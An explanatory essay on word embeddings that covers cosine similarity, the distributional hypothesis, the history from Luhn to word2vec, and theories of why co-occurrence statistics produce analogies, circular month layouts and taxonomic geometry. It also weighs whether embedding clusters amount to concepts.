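# Embedding spaces and meaning: nearest neighbours, clusters and whether they amount to concepts

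## What an embedding is and what the dispute is about

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a piece of a word or a whole text. Search systems use embeddings to find documents that match a query in meaning even when the two share no words. Language models turn all text into embeddings before they do anything else with it. Items with similar meanings usually get similar lists, so we can think of the lists as positions in a space, with "cat" near "dog" and far from "carburettor". Related words form clusters in this space, with animals in one part and foods in another, without anyone having sorted them.

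Some researchers think positions and regions in an embedding space function as concepts. Others think a cluster of neighbouring words only records which words writers use in similar ways, like a computer-compiled thesaurus.

### Vectors, distances and neighbours

In mathematics, a list of numbers is called a vector, and the number of entries is its dimension. A vector with two entries is a point on a sheet of paper, and one with three is a point in a room. Nobody can picture a vector with 300 entries, but the same formulas for length, angle and distance apply.

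Counting is the simplest way to give a word a vector. Choose some context words, go through a large body of text, and record how often each context word turns up near the word of interest. Suppose the context words are "pet", "fur" and "road", and the (invented) counts are these:

| | pet | fur | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results (this sum is the dot product), then divide by the two lengths:

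cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

For cat and dog, the dot product is 8×9 + 6×5 + 0×1 = 102. The lengths are √(64 + 36) = 10 and √(81 + 25 + 1) ≈ 10.34, so the cosine is about 0.99, which means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Dog and car overlap only because "dog" appeared once near "road", and their cosine is 0.10. Cat and car have no context in common, so their cosine is 0 and their vectors are at right angles.

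Real counts behave the same way. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, "information" occurs 3,982 times near "data", 3,325 times near "computer" and 5 times near "pie". They calculate its cosine as 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

The main alternative is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind. In the toy table it also puts "cat" closer to "dog" (1.7) than to "car" (13.5). But the two measures can differ. A rarer word, "kitten", with counts (4, 3, 0), points in exactly the same direction as "cat", so the cosine is 1, yet it lies 5 units from "cat", farther away than "dog" is. That distance reflects only how often people write the word. Jurafsky and Martin prefer a measure that ignores length because frequent words have longer vectors. Either measure works if every vector is first scaled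 to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos and both put the neighbours in the same order.

A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors are closest to its own under the chosen measure. When the vocabulary is small, one can find them by computing the word's cosine with every other word and sorting the results. For "frog", one widely used set of embeddings gives frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard and eleutherodactylus. The list contains a plural, a close relative, four scientific names for groups of frogs, and a lizard. The cosines rank these words by closeness but don't show what kind of relation each one has to "frog".

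A cluster is a group of vectors closer to one another than to the rest. The clusters depend on both the vectors and the procedure used to group them. In the toy table, a rule that joins any two words with a cosine above 0.5 puts cat and dog in one cluster and leaves car alone. Raising the threshold to 0.995 gives three clusters of one word each, while lowering it to 0.05 puts all three words in one cluster, because dog and car then count as similar enough to join. Schütze, in *Word Space*, an early-1990s paper on vectors from newspaper text, objected to clustering words for roughly this reason. Any division into classes separates some words from close neighbours, and words on opposite sides of a large class are only distantly related.

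### The several vectors of a single word

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up one stored vector for each token. This vector is a static embedding, meaning it does not change with context. "Mouse" has the same one in a sentence about cheese and in a sentence about computers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these input vectors as, in effect, the model's lexicon.

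The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. A contextual embedding is the vector that a layer computes for a token in a particular sentence. After a few layers, the "mouse" that ran and the "mouse" that broke have different vectors.

At its output, the model also has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, which it uses to predict the next token. It takes the dot product of each unembedding vector with the last contextual embedding, and a higher score means a more probable token. Some models use the static embeddings as unembedding vectors, while others have a separate set. Either way, "the embedding of *mouse*" is ambiguous, and a finding about the static vectors may not hold for the contextual ones.

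A count vector has one entry per context word, often 10,000 to 50,000 in total. Nearly all the entries are zero, and each has an obvious meaning. Learned word embeddings typically have between 50 and 1,000 entries, few of them zero, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the individual dimensions have no clear interpretation. A reader therefore has to compare vectors to find out what a learned embedding captures about a word.

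### The distributional hypothesis

Embeddings can be expected to work because of the distributional hypothesis, which linguists arrived at in the 1950s and which holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The American linguist Zellig Harris observed that near-synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in the same contexts, and proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their contexts. The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from a 1957 survey of linguistic theory by the British linguist J. R. Firth. Language Log's *Back to Bacon* points out that Firth's paragraph has a footnote to Wittgenstein, whose late philosophy tied the meaning of a word to its use.

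Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers don't know. In their example sentences, ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and its leaves go with salty sauces. A reader who has met spinach and chard in similar sentences will correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. "Ongchoi" and "spinach" need never occur in the same sentence, because the guess depends on their having the same neighbouring words, which linguists call second-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "said" are also related in this way, whereas "wrote" and "book" have first-order co-occurrence because they appear near each other.

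The distributional hypothesis is an inference from effect to cause. Writers use words with similar meanings in similar contexts, so we infer from similar contexts that two words have similar meanings. This inference depends on the assumption that nothing else produces the same pattern, but opposite meanings can produce it too, as with "hot" and "cold", which appear in much the same contexts.

Harris and Firth also meant different things by a word's company. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and found that their theories diverge in many ways. Harris dealt only with the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth wanted words studied in a wider setting that included more than other words. Lücking, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution is not enough*, go further and argue that the distributional hypothesis cannot support a theory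 of meaning by itself, and that Firth knew this. Today's embeddings descend from Harris's narrower idea, though people usually quote Firth.

### From Luhn's fields to word2vec

The idea of meaning as a position in a space predates the models that now compute embeddings. In 1953 Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, suggested thinking of a concept as "a field in a multi-dimensional array" and of a topic as the region where several such fields overlap. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* (Karlgren and Kanerva, 2021) calls this probably the first vector-space formulation. Luhn's *A new method of recording and searching information* (1953) explains that the person who files a document and the person who later looks for it rarely pick the same specific terms. To address this, Luhn proposed a dictionary of broader key terms and a search that would accept a document matching some fixed fraction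 of the terms in the query. In this scheme people chose the concepts, which were then used to position documents in the space.

In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues also used dimensions supplied by people, treating ratings of words on a few scales as coordinates. On three such scales, "heartbreak" scores 2.5 for pleasantness, 5.7 for intensity of emotion and 3.6 for control.

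Karen Spärck Jones, in a Cambridge thesis of 1964, tried to derive the groupings from the words themselves. Her work aimed to produce a thesaurus, although Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, describes it as vectors based on one. Sparck Jones (1965), in *Experiments in Semantic Classification*, set out the method. She collected "rows" of words that can replace one another in at least one sentence, such as "act, statute", "act, deed" and "act, pretence, sham", mostly from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. She coded each row as ones and zeros according to the words in it, and a clustering program then grouped the rows that had words in common. An earlier paper, Sparck Jones (1961), had already called the resulting classes "conceptual groupings", so the link between word classes and concepts, now in dispute, was in the terminology from the start. The trial covered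 21 words and 500 rows, and Machová, reviewing the published thesis, *Synonymy and Semantic Classification*, reported that the results were only partly satisfactory.

Spärck Jones relied on a dictionary and a native speaker's judgement because, in 1965, scanning running text by machine was an exceedingly inefficient way to learn about meaning. Latent semantic analysis, which grew out of document search in the late 1980s, took that approach with more text and faster computers. The method starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each paragraph, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph. It takes the logarithm of each count, gives less weight to words spread evenly over many paragraphs, and then compresses the table to about 300 dimensions.

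The compression is the important step. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, explain it with three houses. Jack, on a hill, estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then adds that all three are on one straight road. The estimates can't all be right, and the best correction is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the correct number of dimensions improved every estimate. Word counts are noisy estimates too, and fitting them all into one space with a limited number of dimensions also gives distances for pairs of words that seldom or never appear together, such as "overweight" and "corpulent", since a writer usually picks one or the other.

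Schütze built 97-dimensional vectors for 54,366 word forms from about 50 million words of the New York Times News Service. The neighbours of "burglar" included "thief", "rob" and "mugging". The neighbours of "Ste." were "dry", "oyster" and "whisky", because the newspaper mostly used the abbreviation in the name of a salmon river in Quebec. Vectors like these describe how a word is used in one body of text, and they describe the language as a whole only to the extent that the text is typical of it.

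Word2vec, software that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, made good embeddings quick to compute. It trains a small classifier to distinguish words that occur near a given word from words drawn at random, and keeps the classifier's weights as the embeddings. The static embeddings inside a language model closely resemble these vectors, but a much larger system uses them.

### Thesaurus or concepts

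One of Schütze's experiments shows how two people can accept the same result and disagree about what it means. He took ten ambiguous words, among them "capital", "plant" and "train". For each occurrence of a word he added up the vectors of the words around it, and a program clustered the sums. He then looked at ten to twenty members of each cluster and gave the cluster a sense: "capital" as goods, "capital" as a seat of government. New occurrences fell into the cluster with the right sense between 89 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the word. (The weakest single sense was "train" meaning to teach, at 69 per cent.)

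On the thesaurus reading, the program separated two patterns of word use and Schütze supplied the senses, so nothing in the vectors was about governments. This fits well with Schütze's own statement that similarity between vectors is the only information in the space. Karlgren and Kanerva make the same point in criticising the habit of averaging vectors. They argue that the sum of the vectors for all the colour words represents a combination of colour words rather than colourfulness, because a vector space adds nothing to the information that went into it.

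Decades earlier, Spärck Jones had pointed out that a reader can learn from a list of synonyms that A means the same as B, but not what A means. She could set aside what the words meant because the people using the classification would already know. A computer that has only the classification lacks that knowledge, and this is the main argument for the thesaurus reading.

Defenders of the concept reading point out that the two uses of "capital" were already separated in the space before Schütze named them, much as a child can tell dogs from cats before learning the word "dog". They argue that if positions in the space let a system treat similar cases alike, apply what it has learned about one word to its neighbours, and respond to a word according to context, then those positions do what concepts do, and it is not obvious what else is missing.

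In 1997, Landauer and Dumais found that latent semantic analysis learned vocabulary from text at about the same rate as schoolchildren, as measured by a multiple-choice synonym test. Their conservative interpretation was that the statistics of word usage contain a substantial part of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions. Their radical interpretation was that people acquire knowledge by the same kind of mechanism. Landauer and Dumais thought it was too early to tell whether the model was a mathematical convenience or corresponded to the real mechanism.

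Both positions still have defenders. Sahlgren (2008), in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, argued that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. Anyone who thinks that meaning includes a link to the world will reject those assumptions. Piantadosi and colleagues put the concept reading in the title of a 2024 paper, *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites that paper, it is still unknown how the success of these models fits into an overall theory of meaning and cognition.

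The answer may also depend on the kind of embedding. A file of word2vec embeddings does nothing until somebody queries it, so it is easily compared to a thesaurus. A contextual embedding in a running language model is one step in a computation that produces the model's behaviour. Someone could consistently hold that the file is like a thesaurus and that the running model has concepts.

### What would count as a concept

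Psychologists usually use "concept" to mean a mental representation that helps a person sort things into kinds, draw conclusions about them and understand words. Philosophers often mean a constituent of thought, such as what the thought that cats purr shares with the thought that cats scratch. Some of them take it to be an ability or an abstract object instead of something in the head. Both groups distinguish a concept from its extension, the set of things it applies to.

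These descriptions suggest six tests. A printed thesaurus would pass or nearly pass some of them, so passing a test supports the concept reading only if a thesaurus would fail that test.

- Recovering categories. Clusters should match kinds of thing, such as birds or tools, when a stated procedure draws them and nobody picks the words by hand. Topics are the thing to watch for. "Coffee" and "cup" belong to the same scene and to different categories, and the choice of context can tip the result either way. Jurafsky and Martin report that when software counted only two words on either side, the neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools. With five words on either side they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood".

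- Graded membership. People judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they waver at the borders. Emerson cites a 1973 experiment by William Labov, whose participants named drawings of containers. They agreed on the typical cups and bowls and were inconsistent about the shapes in between. Distance from the middle of a cluster ought to follow such judgements.

- General-to-specific order. Every dog is an animal and not the other way round. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so closeness alone cannot express this and something else in the space has to. One proposal is that a general word should occur in all the contexts of the words beneath it. It runs into trouble with "mane", which writers use of lions and hardly ever of animals.

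- Combination and dependence on context. A person who has the concepts of stone and of lion can work out that a stone lion does not bite. The same person has no difficulty with "school" as a building, an institution or a group of fish. A static embedding gives "school" one position for all three, so this test falls mostly on contextual embeddings and on whatever operation combines them.

- Use by the system itself. A researcher may find a tidy cluster that plays no part in what the model does. The way to check is an intervention: change the vector inside the running model and see whether the output changes as predicted. A thesaurus has no counterpart to this test, because the only user of a thesaurus is the person reading it.

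- Application to things. Someone with the concept of a cat can usually tell which things are cats. For a vector to do the same, a particular animal, or a picture of one, must somehow have a place in the space too, and there must be a rule for how near is near enough. Emerson argues from this that a single point cannot represent a concept, and that a region, or a classifier that accepts some things and rejects others, might. The test needs some care with abstract words. Sparck Jones observed that "resentment" and "infinity" have no clear physical reference, and people have those concepts all the same.

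## Theory: why word statistics place similar words near each other

Word2vec learns from running text alone, without definitions, synonyms or categories, yet it gives "cat" and "dog" nearby vectors. Since 2014, theorists have mostly explained why. Training compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics into a few hundred numbers per word, and the table already contains much of the structure that people find in embeddings.

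### Training word2vec

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that theorists usually analyse. A skip-gram model learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word itself. Negative sampling also trains it to reject wrong neighbours.

1. Give every word two vectors of random numbers. The word vector is the one people keep as the embedding. The context vector stands for the same word when it turns up as a neighbour of another. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, suggest a reason for having both: "dog" hardly ever occurs near "dog", so that pair should get a low score, but the dot product of a vector with itself can never be negative.
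2. Thin out the common words. If a word makes up a share f of the text, delete each occurrence with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is usually about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences.
3. Go through the remaining text and pair each word with its neighbours. The window reaches a random number of words to each side, up to a set maximum, so close neighbours enter more pairs than distant ones.
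4. For each real pair, such as (spinach, garlic), make k false pairs by keeping "spinach" and drawing the other word at random. Common words come up more often in the draw, though less than in proportion to their frequency. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 false pairs useful with small bodies of text, while 2 to 5 could be enough with large ones.
5. Estimate the probability that each pair is real as σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c)), where w is the word vector and c the context vector. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a large positive one gives a probability near 1.
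6. Correct the vectors. For a real pair, add η(1 − σ(w·c)) c to the word vector, where η is a small step size. For a false pair, subtract ησ(w·c) c. The context vectors move by the same rule. If the estimate was already right, almost nothing changes.

"Ongchoi" and "spinach" both occur near "garlic" and "rice", so training keeps moving their word vectors towards the same context vectors, and the two end up close together. Training also needs false pairs of words and contexts, because without them it could succeed by making all the vectors identical. Goldberg and Levy note that if every dot product were about 40, every real pair would get a probability of practically 1.

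They also point out that removing some occurrences of common words before forming the pairs makes the window reach further across the original text, so the resulting similarities are more topical.

Goldberg and Levy called this account of why the method works "very hand-wavy". They answered the question of why word2vec produces good representations with "We don't really know."

### A compressed table of PMI values

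Later in 2014, Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* derived the values that the dot products approach during training. The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take any value independently of the others. Over the whole of training, a word w and a context word c appear as a real pair #(w,c) times and as a false pair about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times, where #(w) and #(c) count the real pairs containing each word and |D| is the total number of real pairs.

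The classifier has to give the same answer every time, and its best answer is to set the odds of "real" to the ratio of those two numbers. In this classifier the logarithm of the odds is the dot product. Therefore

w · c = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they co-occur than chance predicts. Suppose one word has probability Pi = 0.01 and the other has Pj = 0.02. By chance, they would make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of all pairs. If they actually make up Pij = 0.0008, four times as many, their PMI is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With five false pairs for each real one, training pushes their dot product towards 1.39 − log 5 ≈ −0.22.

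Shifted PMI values can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Word2vec is trained to find two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose dot products reproduce the large one. This matrix factorisation gives the distributional hypothesis an algebraic form. Two words with identical rows must have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, only one vector can satisfy that, so the two words share a position. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors because their rows are similar.

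In practice, the vectors never have enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. Word and context vectors of 500 dimensions have about 190 million entries in total, so most of the table's detail is lost. Word2vec's training allows more error on rare pairs than on frequent ones, but Levy and Goldberg could not say exactly which compressed version of the table results. They also knew of no formal proof that training gives similar words high dot products.

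### The closed-form account

Pairs of words that almost never co-occur have enormous negative PMI values, so a method that minimises squared error on the PMI table uses most of its capacity to fit them. Word2vec's solution is therefore far from the closest approximation to the table that fits in the available dimensions.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, got further by simplifying the training objective itself. They replaced it with an approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small, and they weighted the word pairs so that frequent ones would not dominate. They could then solve for the result of training. The vectors factorise a different table, M*, whose entries are

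M*ij = (Pij − PiPj) / ½(Pij + PiPj)

For the pair above, the numerator is 0.0008 − 0.0002 = 0.0006 and the denominator is half of 0.0010, so M* is 1.2, compared with a PMI of 1.39. The two measures are nearly equal for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts. At 1.1 times chance, both are about 0.095. For a pair that never co-occurs, PMI is minus infinity but M* is only −2, so rare pairs can no longer dominate.

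The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of scores, one for each word. If you replace each word's score with the sum of all the words' scores, weighted by the entries in that word's row of the table, you get the same pattern multiplied by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the table. An embedding with d dimensions consists of the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rotating the whole space changes nothing, since only dot products matter. During training, the model learns these patterns one after another, roughly from the largest eigenvalue down.

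Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. They compared word2vec with direct factorisations of several tables. They scored each method on a set of analogies and on MEN, a standard set of word pairs that people have rated for relatedness.

| Source of the vectors | Analogies | MEN |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
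| M* | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| PMI with negative values set to 0 | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Factorising M* comes close to word2vec on both MEN and the analogies, without training by trial and error. The top three methods score almost the same on MEN, so the reasons to prefer M* to the trimmed PMI table are that it does better on the analogies and its patterns match word2vec's more closely.

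The largest patterns have recognisable themes. The words nearest the first include "jones", "scott" and "gary", those nearest the second "government", "council" and "national", and those nearest the third "adjacent", "located" and "built". Karkada and colleagues call these patterns "topic-level" concepts. They correspond to what Wikipedia articles are about (people, governments, places), which is quite different from kinds of thing such as birds or tools. By the hundredth pattern, the nearest words are "il", "northern", "di" and "worker", which have no visible theme.

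The theory covers only word2vec-like models and assumes that each word has the same vector as a word and as a context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified model of next-token prediction, where concepts again emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text. Nobody has an equally complete solution for a full language model, which has many layers between its input and output.

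### Analogies from attributes

Word2vec became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word, excluding those three, is often "queen". Mikolov and colleagues reported that Madrid − Spain + France lands nearest to Paris, and their best model solved 61 per cent of a large set of such analogies. In the ideal case, the four words in an analogy form a parallelogram, because the step from "man" to "king" has the same length and direction as the step from "woman" to "queen".

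*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gave exact conditions for such analogies, using a shifted version of PMI, but only for vectors assumed to reproduce the whole table without error. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) start by modelling where the word statistics come from. They suppose that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and that each attribute raises or lowers co-occurrence independently of the others.

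Here is a small case with invented numbers. Words that agree on royalty co-occur 1.6 times as often as chance predicts and words that disagree 0.4 times. For gender the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. Take "duchess", a royal and feminine word, as the context:

- queen: 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4
- king: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8
- woman: 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6
- man: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Dividing king by man and multiplying by woman gives 0.8 / 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4, the value for queen. PMI is a logarithm, so division becomes subtraction and multiplication becomes addition, and king − man + woman = queen holds exactly for this context word and every other, and therefore for the vectors. Without the logarithm, the sum would be 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, half the right value. Consistent with this, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from the logarithmic table of Wikipedia text solved more analogies than vectors from the raw ratios.

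Their model also explains the odd earlier finding that an analogy still works after someone deletes every sentence containing both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table, but only 256 of those cells belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Blanking them barely disturbs the large patterns, because the effect of gender is spread over all the other cells. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding cells in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little. In a simulation with twelve attributes, the analogies still worked after they discarded 85 per cent of the possible words and added noise.

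Real words are less orderly. Korchinski and colleagues note that a word like "bank" has several senses, whose statistics are mixed in one row, and that some attributes depend on others, since something must be an animal to be a bird.

### What the analogy test measures

The usual analogy test excludes the input words from the search, a flaw that Mikolov and colleagues mention in passing. A search for the word nearest to king − man + woman therefore cannot return "king", "man" or "woman". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) reports that when those answers are allowed, most results take the form "man is to king as woman is to king". The exclusion also affects a much-quoted example of bias, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", because the original code could not have returned "doctor", whatever the vectors were.

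Software that completes the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?" may get the right answer just by picking the nearest neighbour of "king". Tal Linzen raised this problem in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), and proposed comparing the method with baselines that ignore the offset, which here is the step from "man" to "woman". *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) recounts that, for plural nouns, Linzen found the nearest neighbour of the singular was the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and adding the offset improved accuracy by only 10 per cent. Even an irrelevant offset can do well. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) applied the step from "man" to "woman" to singular nouns such as "apple" and got the plural 76 per cent of the time.

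These results discredit the scores, including the analogy column in the table above, as measures of how well the vectors encode relations, but they don't show that the relations are missing. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) makes this point, and a made-up example in two dimensions shows why it is right. The first coordinate is gender, and the second holds everything else that separates the use of "queen" from the use of "king". "King" is at (0, 0), "queen" is at (1, 1.5), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (1, 0). Adding that step to "king" gives (1, 0), which is 1 unit from "king" and 1.5 from "queen". The unrestricted test therefore returns "king", even though both pairs differ by the same amount on gender.

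In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues looked for the regular component directly. They took about 30 pairs of words with the same relation, such as "went" and "going", and computed the difference vector for each pair. One direction stood out well above a random-looking remainder, which would not happen if the differences had nothing in common. They found the same pattern for other relations. The more the direction stood out for a relation, the better the vectors did on analogies of that kind. This measurement involves no search for the nearest word, so excluding the inputs cannot inflate it.

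I therefore expect a relation such as gender to have a common direction in the space, but the two words in a pair often differ more in other directions, so the parallelogram describes the average over many pairs fairly well and most individual pairs poorly.

### Circles and maps from continuous attributes

Some attributes have more than two values, such as a month's place in the year or a city's latitude and longitude. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show what happens when co-occurrence depends only on the distance between such values.

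Suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 to the opposite one. Let the scores be 1 for winter, 0 for spring, −1 for summer and 0 for autumn. Multiplying the similarity matrix by these scores gives winter 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8 and spring 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Summer and autumn likewise become −0.8 and 0. This multiplies every score by 0.8, so the scores form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. Scores of 1 for spring, −1 for autumn and 0 for the other two form another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Using the two eigenvectors as the axes of a graph puts winter on the right, spring at the top, summer on the left and autumn at the bottom. The similarities alone therefore place the seasons on a circle in calendar order.

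With twelve months, the same calculation gives sine and cosine waves. The slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalue and produces the circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Years of history don't wrap round, so they form an open curve. Places form a bent sheet whose main directions vary gradually across the map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings from Wikipedia and, with good agreement, in text embedding models and inside large language models. The theory also explains why researchers can read a year or a latitude from a language model's vectors with a weighted sum. A few slow waves are enough to approximate a straight line.

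They then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from a table of 25,000 words. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" are also seasonal, so the position of "December" can come from its co-occurrence with "ski", even if it never appears near "January". The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, could not restore the circle.

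The researchers left May out of that test, presumably because "may" is usually a verb. When a language model's prompt makes clear that May is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory covers only static embeddings, so it cannot yet explain this.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this idea from calendars to arbitrary symmetries, with musical chords as one example. In Bach's chorales, transposing or inverting two chords together leaves the rate at which they co-occur roughly the same. That symmetry accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the chords' co-occurrence, and the chord embeddings have the shape it predicts.

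### Taxonomies

Words in a taxonomy co-occur in yet another pattern. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet, a hand-built database of English that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They found that the average value of M* falls approximately exponentially as the number of links between two words grows. For example, "tree" co-occurs more with "plant" than with "organism".

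The three similarity values from the seasons example can also be arranged as a family tree, with bird and fish on one branch and flower and tree on the other. Each word has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.2 to the two words on the other branch.

| Pattern | bird | fish | flower | tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
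| Bird against fish | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For example, in the second pattern the new score for bird is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The broad division into animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones. A two-dimensional embedding would keep the first two patterns, separate animals from plants, and put bird and fish at the same point. More dimensions add the finer distinctions. Nava and Wyart prove that this happens in any regular two-way tree of this kind, provided similarity is positive and falls with distance.

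The prediction was tested on small trees sampled from WordNet, each with three levels of two-way branching and so 15 words. For each tree, the test compared the main directions of the actual vectors with the predicted ones, using first one direction, then two, and so on up to 15. It covered word2vec-style embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In both cases the match was much closer than when the words were shuffled among the vectors, and this held for trees from many parts of WordNet, including those under "organism" and "cognition".

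Shuffled words are a weak baseline, since any vectors that kept animals with animals would beat them. The comparison is stricter when it uses few directions, because the first directions must then capture the broad divisions. Nava and Wyart also chose favourable nouns, which were unambiguous within their set, stored by Gemma as single tokens and easy to fit into neat trees. The result is good evidence that taxonomies shape these spaces, but weaker evidence about how they shape the rest of the vocabulary.

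It also doesn't fully capture the general-to-specific order that a concept needs. The number of links between two words, like their cosine similarity, is the same in both directions, so the divisions don't show which word is more general. In the theory, some of the patterns, including the largest, vary only with a word's level in the tree, but a reader of the vectors would still have to know which end is the top.

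### Two explanations of the same right angle

Kiho Park and colleagues had already found a hierarchical geometry in language models and explained it differently in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). As Nava and Wyart describe their view, a concept has a vector because the vector can be used to steer the model. Moving the model's internal state along the vector should make the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones. For example, changing "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model writes about, but not whether it writes about an animal. So whatever "bird" adds to "animal" should be at a right angle to the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues measured this angle for many pairs of parent and child concepts in WordNet and found it close to 90 degrees.

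Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on Gemma and on artificial vectors computed only from the exponential fall in co-occurrence. Both gave angles near 90 degrees, while substituting a random parent gave clearly different angles. Nobody trained the artificial vectors for any task, so a right angle is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word embeddings may be useful for function "but is not driven by it".

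The four-word example suggests that the right angle is even easier to obtain. Suppose the vector for "animal" is the average of the vectors for bird and fish. The dot product of bird with this average is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, and the average's dot product with itself is also 0.75, so the dot product of (bird − animal) with animal is 0. The same is true for the average of any two vectors of equal length, whatever they stand for. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate method to estimate concept vectors, but they too build a parent's vector from the words beneath it, so some of the right angle may come from the procedure. If so, it doesn't favour either explanation.

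*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method works only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it cannot test, for example, whether Babe Ruth comes under "baseball player".

### Origin and use

Even if the statistical account is right in every detail, for language models as well as word2vec, it would explain only how the months came to lie on a circle, not whether a language model uses the circle to work out which month comes five months after November. A file of word2vec embeddings has the circle too, so finding it in a language model is not enough to show that the model relies on it.

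A language model may still use structure that comes from word statistics. Training rewards better predictions, so if the months already lie in a circle that helps with prediction, later layers may come to depend on it. Karkada and colleagues, who derived the circle from word counts, think this happens, and cite work on language models that use circular structure for modular addition and analogy-like offsets for completing relations. Their own proofs neither support this claim nor rule it out.

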